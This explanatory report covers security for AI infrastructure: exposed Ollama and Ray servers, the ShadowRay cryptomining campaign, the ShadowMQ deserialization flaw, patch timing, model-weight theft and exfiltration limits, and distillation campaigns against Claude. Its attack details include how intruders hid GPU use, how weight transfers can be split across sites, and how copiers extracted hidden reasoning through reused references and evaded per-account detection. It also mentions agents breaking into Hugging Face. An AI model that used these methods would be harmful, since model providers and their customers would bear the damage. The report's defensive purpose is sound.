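A firm that doesn't want to trust another company with its prompts or weights can run an open-weight model itself, but it then takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS, notes that hosted providers limit how fast customers can send requests, watch for misuse and employ fraud teams. They also have to identify each customer to send a bill. A firm that bills nobody can easily leave out the login, and its model will work just as well without one.

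### Why private tools end up public

Many tools for running models are designed as if everyone who can reach them can be trusted. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, requires no login. According to SentinelLABS, it accepts connections only from the same machine until the user changes one setting. People change it to use the model from another device, which exposes the model to the whole internet if no firewall blocks outside traffic. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollama as public by default, which conflicts with SentinelLABS's more specific account. The paper also reports that many exposed servers had security certificates made out to "localhost", a computer's name for itself, which suggests that the owners expected only local use.

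Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines, carries more risk because anyone who can reach its control page can submit a job containing any code.

### How many servers are exposed

Companies such as Censys, Shodan and FOFA scan the internet and record which programs answer at each address. Researchers search these records for signs of an AI tool, such as the title of its start page. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 tools, then sent test requests to the servers. SentinelLABS and Censys tracked Ollama for 293 days, while Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single point in time. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) repeated a Shodan search that Cisco's researchers had run seven months earlier. The broadest recent count, in Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026), covers 43 tools.

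| Count | Date | Number | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, 15 tools | April 2025 | 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama | Includes general programming tools and servers that did not respond |
| SentinelLABS, Ollama | 293 days | 175,108 hosts | Adds up every host seen; 36% appeared only once |
| Censys, Ollama | September 2025 | 10,600 hosts | Covers a single moment |
| Insecure Stack, Ollama | April 2026 | Over 25,000 hosts, up from 1,139 | Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama |
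| Censys, 43 tools | 2026 | Over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025 | An exposed tool may still require a login |

Censys's count for 43 tools rose by about 60% in nine months. This is the best evidence of growth, because the same company made both counts.

Far fewer servers let strangers use a model. Only 14.7% of the Ollama servers in Hou and colleagues' count answered any test request, and 0.19%, or about 300, answered a chat request. In Censys' snapshot, 1,500 of 10,600 servers replied to a prompt. The rate depends on the tool. Only 0.3% of servers running vLLM, a widely used inference server, and 0.02% of those running Open WebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, answered any request.

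The largest figure for a single tool is also the least certain. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, based on Shodan data, compared with a few thousand in early 2024. Only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Honeypots can make up most of such a count. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Shodan listed more than 240,000 servers for Confluence, a program for company wikis, of which about 4,000 were genuine. If the same share of the Ray servers were genuine, there would be about 3,800. Nobody has measured the share for Ray, but a month earlier Censys found a total of 183,000 for 43 tools, which also makes 230,000 genuine Ray servers doubtful unless Censys left Ray out.

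Attackers look for these servers. Between February and June 2026, honeypots run by the security company Zenity received tens of thousands of requests checking whether a server was running and which models it had, according to Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* (2026). An intruder can use an open server to write spam at the owner's expense. The danger is greater if the model can operate other software, as the models on 48% of the hosts SentinelLABS studied could.

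Nobody can close all these servers at once. A cloud provider can warn its customers or shut down their machines, but 56% of the hosts SentinelLABS studied were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet connections.

### The campaign against Ray clusters

Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software. In early November 2025 they found attackers taking over exposed Ray clusters. The attacks may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent Ray servers a small test job that made any vulnerable server contact an outside address. They then submitted real jobs and used the error messages in Ray's job history to fix any that failed.

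Lateral movement took almost no effort because Ray is built to run code on every machine in a cluster. The attackers used its scheduler to start their program on each node, and they did not need to escape a container or use a stolen password.

The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, preferably on expensive GPUs. To avoid notice, they used about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid their GPU use so that Ray's control page showed 0%. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also shut down rival miners, installed a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic, and used captured clusters to find new victims.

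The owners risked losing data as well as computing time. The attackers stole database passwords, and one server exposed 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for storing code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub removed their new account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. These removals interrupted the updates but left the clusters open.

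The weakness, CVE-2023-48022, had been public for two years. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, had fixed four other reported flaws but not the missing login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray's purpose is to run whatever code users send, so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. It worried that users would rely on a login and neglect network security, but it promised to add a login as an extra layer.

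The fear was reasonable, since Keras's "safe mode" had made users overconfident in the same way. But the warning in Ray's documentation, like vCluster's advice against sharing nodes, protected only users who followed it. A login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to clusters whose owners had misconfigured the firewall.

Ray version 2.52.0 added a login based on a single shared token, which Ray's *Token Authentication* lists as off by default. A security company then registered that default as a separate vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the catalogue's administrators rejected the registration in December 2025, citing the security model of Ray's maker, Anyscale. Anyscale now plans to turn the login on by default, according to VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*.

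Updating Ray does not close an exposed cluster to outsiders unless the owner also turns on the login, so a tool that only compares version numbers may miss the problem. The owner has to check whether outsiders can reach the cluster, and Anyscale offers a free program for this.

### One unsafe pattern in several inference servers

A large model may run as several processes on different GPUs or machines, and these processes exchange data over a network. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes several inference servers that used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to send this data. They unpacked each message with a convenient function that uses pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens it. The connections required no login, so anyone who could reach one could take over the server.

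Oligo's researchers first saw the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other projects, where developers had copied whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both for Max Server.

| Program | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a data-only format, October 2024 |
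| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but checks that the sender has a secret key, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

The four fixes took eight months. If the projects had all depended on one shared library, its maintainers could have fixed the flaw once, and a dependency list would have shown who needed the fix. Copied code doesn't appear in such a list, so each project has to discover that it has the flaw, and each firm has to follow the announcements of every inference server it runs.

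Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It says some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but most may have nothing to do with AI, because many other programs use ZeroMQ. Firms can protect all of these programs by letting only the cluster's own machines reach the connections.

### Ten hours to the first attack

On 8 April 2026 the developers of marimo, a notebook program for writing and running Python code, announced a flaw that let strangers run commands without logging in. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The intruder stole credentials in under three minutes. Nobody had published attack code, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker worked from the announcement.

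More attackers followed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update* (2026) counts 662 attack events from 11 internet addresses between 11 and 14 April. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack on 23 April, two weeks too late for any firm that waited for that warning.

The Ray flaw became public in late November 2023, and attackers were using it before the end of that year. The two cases show that defenders may have anything from a few hours to a few weeks before attacks begin. Two cases are too few to establish a typical time, and Sysdig can report only the first attack it saw.

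A GPU fleet can rarely move that fast. Before updating a driver, staff usually drain a machine, which means giving it no new jobs and letting the current ones finish. Suppose a fleet has N machines and staff update b of them at a time. If draining takes d hours, updating and restarting takes u hours, and staff first spend t hours reading the announcement and testing the fix, the whole fleet takes

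t + (N/b)·(d + u).

Suppose staff update 1,000 machines in groups of 50, one group at a time, and each group takes four hours to drain of running jobs and half an hour to update. Updating them all would take 90 hours, before any testing. If jobs can save their progress and stop within 15 minutes, the total falls to 15 hours. Even then, to finish within 9 hours and 41 minutes, including three hours of testing, staff would have to take 125 machines out of service at a time.

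At 45 minutes per machine, the update takes 750 machine-hours, or about 0.1% of a month's capacity, whatever the size of the groups. The obstacle to larger groups is that an eighth of the fleet would be unavailable at once while customers are using it. A provider that updates once a month, like many of the GPU clouds in SemiAnalysis's tests, leaves a new flaw unpatched for 15 days on average, even if every update goes to plan.

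The flaws that outsiders can reach are often the quickest to deal with. Staff can update a notebook server in minutes, or block access to it with one firewall rule. A driver flaw takes longer to fix, but an attacker normally needs to be able to run a program on the machine to exploit it. This requirement doesn't protect GPU clouds, because every tenant can already run programs there.

### Whether AI has made attacks faster

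Nanos and colleagues found little evidence in public records of the sharp change that laboratories and security companies describe, though they had expected to find it. They cite the claim that Anthropic's Mythos model found "thousands of vulnerabilities", many of them previously unknown, and warnings that AI has changed the pace of cybersecurity. The number of new CVEs per quarter for five basic tools, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and NVIDIA's GPU driver, showed no clear rise. The Linux kernel was heading for a record month in August 2026, but June had been about average.

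Nanos and colleagues did find exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software, reported significantly more vulnerabilities than comparable organisations. But members may want to advertise their progress, and the researchers admit that they ran many other tests that found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also had more CVEs, but developers were changing that software quickly and more people were using it. Google's Chrome team reported a steep rise in bug fixes with the help of AI agents, including one for a flaw that had been in the browser for 13 years.

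The numbers also depend on which software one counts. According to SOCRadar, the whole catalogue received almost three times as many entries in August 2026 as a year earlier. Part of that increase could come from changes in who reports flaws and how.

CVE counts are a poor measure of attack speed. They measure how many flaws people find and publish, so they could stay flat even if attackers began exploiting each published flaw twice as fast. They could also miss discoveries, because human reviewers are overwhelmed and some developers see little point in a slow disclosure process for bugs that anyone with the same model can find. Nanos and colleagues looked for signs that engineers were skipping the process and found none.

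A laboratory's list of discoveries is good evidence of what its model can do, but not of how often criminals use such models. Individual attacks are better evidence of criminal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from one worker to several clusters in less than a day, so AI can already carry out a fast intrusion. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the code used against Ray, because the code contained the explanatory comments that models tend to add. Neither case shows whether the average attack has become faster, and a skilled person could also have attacked marimo within ten hours.

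AI has clearly sped up the discovery of flaws in some software, but its effect on the usual time between a flaw's announcement and the first attack remains uncertain. Researchers could settle the question by measuring that time in the same way over several years, for a broad set of flaws. Either way, a firm with a server on the internet has to plan for an attack within hours of an announcement, since attackers have already moved that fast.

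### When to wait and when to patch

The poisoned LiteLLM releases are a reason to wait some days before installing anything new, but marimo is a reason to install a fix the same day. For a firm that usually waits and only occasionally installs a fix at once, the risk of getting malware is much smaller than the risk of leaving a flaw unpatched. Between 24 March and 21 October 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI for a total of two and a half to three hours. Someone who installed the newest version once, at a random moment in that period, had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting malware. A program that fetched every release within minutes would have installed malware both times.

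Waiting to install updates therefore matters most when they are routine and automatic. Installing a single urgent fix right away adds much less risk than leaving a known flaw open to the internet. A team can decide whether to wait by checking who can reach the vulnerable program.

| Who can reach the program | What to do |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | Block access within the hour, and update before reopening it |
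| Untrusted tenants, or strangers whose files it opens | Update at once, draining shared machines first; pause the service if no fix exists |
| Only the firm's own staff and programs, with attacks reported | Update within a day |
| Only the firm's own staff and programs, with no attacks reported | Keep the usual seven-day wait |

The time limits are judgements, and a firm with little to lose could relax them. If attackers can exploit a flaw without logging in, the team should assume that attacks begin as soon as the flaw becomes public.

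Blocking access first resolves much of the conflict, because it removes the immediate danger without requiring the firm to install anything. For Ray clusters, it was the only remedy until Ray added a login. It also suits a LiteLLM gateway, which usually needs to serve only the firm's own applications. Censys reports that attackers have used a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208, that lets outsiders query the gateway's database without logging in. A firm that had kept its gateway off the internet could take a day to examine the fix before installing it.

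When a team does install a fix early, it should choose the oldest version that contains the fix, since people have had the most time to examine that one. For marimo, this was version 0.23.0. An attacker could also disguise malware as an urgent fix, so the team should confirm the version number in a source that the project's accounts do not control, such as the CVE entry. It can then try the update on one machine that holds no valuable credentials and check for unexpected outgoing traffic before updating the rest.

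Someone has to be available to apply the rule, because an announcement made at six in the evening could lead to an attack before staff arrive the next morning. A small firm may therefore do better to keep its model servers off the internet permanently than to promise a fast response. If a vulnerable server was open to the internet after the announcement, the team should also replace every credential on it, because the marimo attacker stole credentials in less than three minutes.

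## Guarding a hosted model against copying

A firm can take its own model server off the internet, but a company that sells a hosted model has to serve strangers, some of whom want to copy it. An attacker who breaks in and steals the weights has the complete model and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. An attacker can also use distillation, which means collecting the model's answers through accounts on the service and training a second model on them. This copies some of the original's abilities without a break-in.

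### How hard the weights are to steal

Discussions of weight theft often use five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
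| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The report lists 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. A laboratory therefore can't reach SL3 with one strong measure. Encrypting disks, for example, achieves little if an employee can copy the decrypted weights to a laptop.

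*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres, describes the attackers at the top level as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Fast patching is not enough against them, because they may use flaws that nobody else has found. Some of the GPU clouds SemiAnalysis tested still had flaws that had been public for a year or more, and would struggle to reach even SL2.

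*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that laboratories do not publicly state which level they meet. They describe their measures or targets instead. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. The controls were meant to protect against non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. By RAND's definitions, that falls short of SL4 and of the part of SL3 that concerns insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's levels for models that reach certain abilities, so it does not show how well the company protects its models today.

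### One model in many data centres

A popular model runs in many places at once. Each group of GPUs that answers requests holds its own copy of the weights, so the number of copies grows with the number of customers. When a company's own data centres are full, it rents space in other companies' data centres.

If each site has a 1% chance a year of having its copy of the model stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% with one site and 18% with twenty. The same arithmetic applies to software components, but a firm that loses one of 200 components still has 199 sound ones, whereas a thief who steals one of a laboratory's twenty copies has the whole model. A careful attacker would also choose the weakest site, so the average site's security is a poor guide to the risk.

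Each new hardware provider brings technicians who can open the servers, administrators who run the network and management ports, and suppliers of network cards and firmware. Renting whole machines and keeping the weights encrypted during use protect against some of these people, but much less against a technician with tools and time.

Automatic checks on the machines take little more work for twenty sites than for two, but people have to inspect each data centre owner's building, staff and suppliers, and inspect them again when something changes. A laboratory could keep its most capable model at a few well-guarded sites, though it would have less capacity and distant customers would get slower answers. It should also remove copies of the weights from outside the data centres. *Security* reports that researchers' laptops still sometimes hold weights, but predicts that this will become less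 common.

### Slowing the way out

Weights are large, and the answers a model sends to its customers are mostly small. A laboratory can use this difference by limiting how much data may leave the place where it keeps the weights. Anthropic's 2025 controls included an early version of such a limit. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is r bits per second, copying them out takes

8S/r seconds.

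One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table also shows the time for a thief who first shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

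Lossless compression shrinks weights stored as 16-bit numbers by only about 30%, because most of their bits look random. Rounding each weight to four bits saves 75% but makes the model slightly worse, which a thief might well accept. Both methods save less if the laboratory already runs the model with fewer bits per weight.

A thief can get around a per-machine limit by splitting the transfer across many machines. If 100 compromised machines each send 10 megabits per second, they can transfer one terabyte in 2.2 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the site's total outgoing traffic. Even if each site is limited to 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to twenty sites could take a twentieth of the weights from each and finish in 11 hours, so somebody also has to monitor the total across all sites.

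A limit on outbound traffic must be high enough for legitimate use. A site that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, sends out 32 megabits per second before any formatting, so it could not operate under a limit of 10 megabits per second. An intruder who hid stolen data in a tenth of that traffic would need 29 days to extract a terabyte, and much less time at a site that also produces images or video. A laboratory can make stolen data harder to hide by sending answers through a separate gateway that accepts only text of a plausible length, and allowing almost nothing else out.

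Staff sometimes need to move a whole model to another site, which would also take nine days at 10 megabits per second. They need a fast route for these transfers that requires approval from two people. A thief will look for that route first. Two-person approval won't stop one who can change the approval rules, as LiteLLM's attacker could with a stolen owner's token.

Slowing the transfer of a stolen model helps only if someone stops it in time. The intruder at Hugging Face kept its access for about 42 hours after it took over a node. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could copy 191 gigabytes in that time, or about a fifth of a one-terabyte model. If the weights were shrunk to a quarter of their size, it could copy about three quarters of them. At 10 gigabits per second, it could copy the full-sized model within 15 minutes.

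These limits do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and they do not protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to research know-how and points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. A laboratory's source code and passwords are also small enough to transfer out in seconds.

### Copying a model through its answers

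Distillation is an ordinary way to build models. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and engineers train a smaller "student" to give similar answers. Laboratories do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that break a competitor's terms and use false accounts to make its model the teacher.

A limit on outgoing traffic will not catch this kind of copying, because the answers are what the provider sells. The largest campaign Anthropic has described involved 151 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) over three months. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the text would come to about 1.2 terabytes, as much as a large model's weights. It would have left at an average of only 1.2 megabits per second.

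In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the letter's figures. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

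| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Included in a total of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, included in the same total |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Included in the same total |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
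| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight model to investigate its intrusion.

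Several of these companies wanted the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and this text is especially useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary and keeps the full reasoning behind an encrypted reference, which its servers can look up later in the conversation. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved such references and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in a new conversation. This didn't require breaking the encryption, because the references still worked outside the conversations they belonged to. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

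Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from altering the text that precedes Claude's reasoning. Stronger safeguards on one model can also shift copying to other models. Z.ai gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards in that area, and switched to an older Claude model and the best model from another US laboratory.

Copying matters beyond lost sales because, in Anthropic's view, a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company also says that models in its own experiments gained significant abilities from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that is right, stopping a campaign halfway may achieve little.

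### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips.

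Google and OpenAI also reported Chinese distillation campaigns in February, according to Uren. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) on the copying of US models. The advisory says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on the laboratories' own records.

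Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The dates may be wrong, or the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the advisory is better evidence that copying happened than of which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

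DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had no comment on the June letter (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

In July, China's commerce ministry rejected an accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called the US accusations groundless and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The September statement does not mention the opening of thousands of accounts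 under false names, which is different from training on the answers of a model that its owner has published for anyone to use.

The ministry has a better point about double standards. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins, and noted Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Either way, a provider still has to deal with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys.

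### Why no single request looks hostile

In one example from Anthropic, copiers prompted the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all concerning the same narrow skill.

Counting requests per account is not enough to detect copying. Alibaba's campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day per account over the 45 days in the June letter, and Moonshot's ten-day operation averaged about six. An ordinary programmer can easily send more. Alibaba's accounts would stand out at the campaign's peak, when they averaged up to 860 exchanges a day. All these figures are averages across every account, including any that Anthropic had already banned, so the busiest accounts were probably more conspicuous.

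Providers therefore look for signs that accounts belong together, such as a shared payment method, the same network, identical timing or similar prompts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large company. Finding these links helps because banning accounts one by one fails. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which was also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

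The pools overlap because many copiers buy access from the same resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a grey market supplies it. Its "transfer stations" relay customers' requests to US models through large numbers of accounts. Uren reports that Chinese users pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers collect free sign-up credits, share one subscription among many people and sell records of users' conversations to model makers.

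Those records are the hardest case for a provider. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on conversations it bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company, probably to collect such conversations. The prompts came from people with real problems, so they lack the repetition that reveals an organised campaign. The provider can detect the resale of its accounts but not the copying.

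Copiers also spread their requests over several laboratories, cloud platforms and marketplaces, each of which sees only part of the traffic. The three agencies advise these companies to compare what they see. Still, only the provider can close an account or change what the model reveals, and its work grows with every customer and reseller.

### What detection costs honest customers

To link accounts, a provider examines who pays for them, where their users connect from and when they work. To confirm a suspicion, it often has to read what those users wrote. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. According to its report, these requests included an engineer's internal code and working passwords. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model and had no agreement with Anthropic, but its investigators still learned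 what they were doing.

Some providers offer business customers a service that stores none of their prompts. This protects a hospital or law firm from leaks but leaves investigators with little to examine. Anthropic describes a research platform, unconnected with distillation, that used such a service to hide its users' requests. A provider could delete the prompts but keep payment and traffic records, which would preserve most of the customers' privacy and many of the clues that link accounts.

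Providers also risk blocking honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are false. A detector that catches 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones would flag 22,500 false accounts and 9,975 honest ones. About three in ten flagged accounts would then be honest. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, the share would be about eight in ten. These figures are assumptions, but false accounts are so much more common than malicious models on Hugging Face that a far larger share of alarms would be real than when scanning for those models.

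Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and ban only those who don't. If 95% of the honest customers in the first example passed, about 500 would lose their accounts instead of nearly 10,000. Some would lack the right documents, and others would refuse to hand them over. Uren describes resellers who forge identity documents or recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. The check still makes each false account more expensive, which matters to someone who needs thousands.

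Linking accounts can also make a mistake affect more users. Students at a university may share a network, and a company's employees may share a payment card. If the provider mistakes such a group for a reseller, it cuts everyone off at once. It should require stronger evidence to ban a group than to slow its access, and have a person review appeals quickly.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the stolen text is less useful for training. This is riskier than a block for honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they may rely on the slightly worse answers and never find out, whereas a blocked customer can complain. Copiers are more likely to notice, since the same advisory says that they test answers for such countermeasures. Hiding the model's full reasoning from everyone, as Anthropic does, at least treats all customers alike, though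 honest developers lose a useful way to find out why the model made a mistake.

Uren doubts that governments can do much better. Export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, which the US lifted at the end of June, probably would have stopped the copying, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. Uren expects the grey market to adapt to anything milder.

### When a thief uses a customer's key

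Resellers and other criminals also use real customers' keys. The provider then sees a valid login from an established account with a good payment history, so the checks on new accounts do not help.

Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys from the companies' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves could use the keys in a LiteLLM gateway the same way. If a thief sells access through a transfer station, the provider may mistake the key's owner for part of the reseller's network and close the owner's account.

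The customer can tell more easily than the provider what normal use looks like. It can give each program its own key, accept requests only from its own servers' addresses where the provider allows this, and replace keys regularly. A spending limit helps even if nobody is monitoring use. If a firm normally spends $200 a day and sets a daily limit of $300, a thief who goes unnoticed for three weeks can run up about $2,100 in charges. A thief who used more would exhaust the daily limit, and the firm would notice when its own requests began to fail.

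## How contracts, standards and laws divide the work

A spending limit on a key helps only if somebody knows the key exists and has the job of setting the limit. Contracts can assign such jobs, as cloud providers' shared responsibility models do. Laws can penalise companies that leave them undone, while most standards only describe how to do them well.

### What firms know about their suppliers

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines how much organisations depend on components they don't control. For the paper, the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, held a workshop with 17 people in September 2025 and reviewed existing research.

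In the survey, 14 of the 18 respondents (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 5 (28%) said it had changed suppliers because of trust or compliance problems. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with a true share of about 52% to 94%. This sample was not random, and it included people from Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, who probably know more about their suppliers than most firms do.

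Plexal and GCSCC explain that a hosted model bundles many layers into one service, which makes it easy to adopt but hides how the provider built and maintains it. They list 11 "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear. One involves build tools that fetch software automatically. In March, attackers used this kind of weakness to reach LiteLLM through a vulnerability scanner.

Firms are advised to extend their existing security practices to AI, train staff, put security requirements in contracts and keep lists of their AI components. The recommendations also include clearer accountability for each component, possibly through regulation and insurance. This advice is sensible but general, and it doesn't specify who should do each job or how long the work takes.

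### Which rules are binding

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must supply products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and controls on who has access. They must also fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. These duties begin on 11 December 2027.

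Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page adds that a fuller notice is due within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market.

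Manufacturers file their reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They must also inform affected users. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026), but small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

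A 24-hour reporting deadline is slow compared with October's attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker was testing stolen logins within hours. Reports can still help authorities connect attacks on several companies and warn users who have not heard about them.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July, under which software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. The Act therefore usually doesn't cover the rented services that AI systems depend on, such as GPU clouds and hosted models, though other EU laws may apply to them.

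The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can cover one part of a chatbot and not another. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers an app installed on a phone, but not a web application used only through a browser, unless the web application supports a covered product. If a firm offers its chatbot as an app, the Act also covers remote processing that the firm designed and that the app needs to function. A model that another company designed and hosts probably does not count as the firm's own processing.

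NIST, the US standards institute, issues guidance that is voluntary for private companies. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025, with 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. Neither document carries fines, but a customer can require a supplier by contract to follow either one.

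| Instrument | Force | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding | Manufacturers | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product security and software lists | Binding | Manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 |
| Commission's guidance on the Act | Advice | Nobody | Adopted July 2026 |
| NIST's draft on AI and cybersecurity | Advice | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Draft of December 2025 |
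| ETSI's baseline for AI | Advice | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Version of April 2025 |

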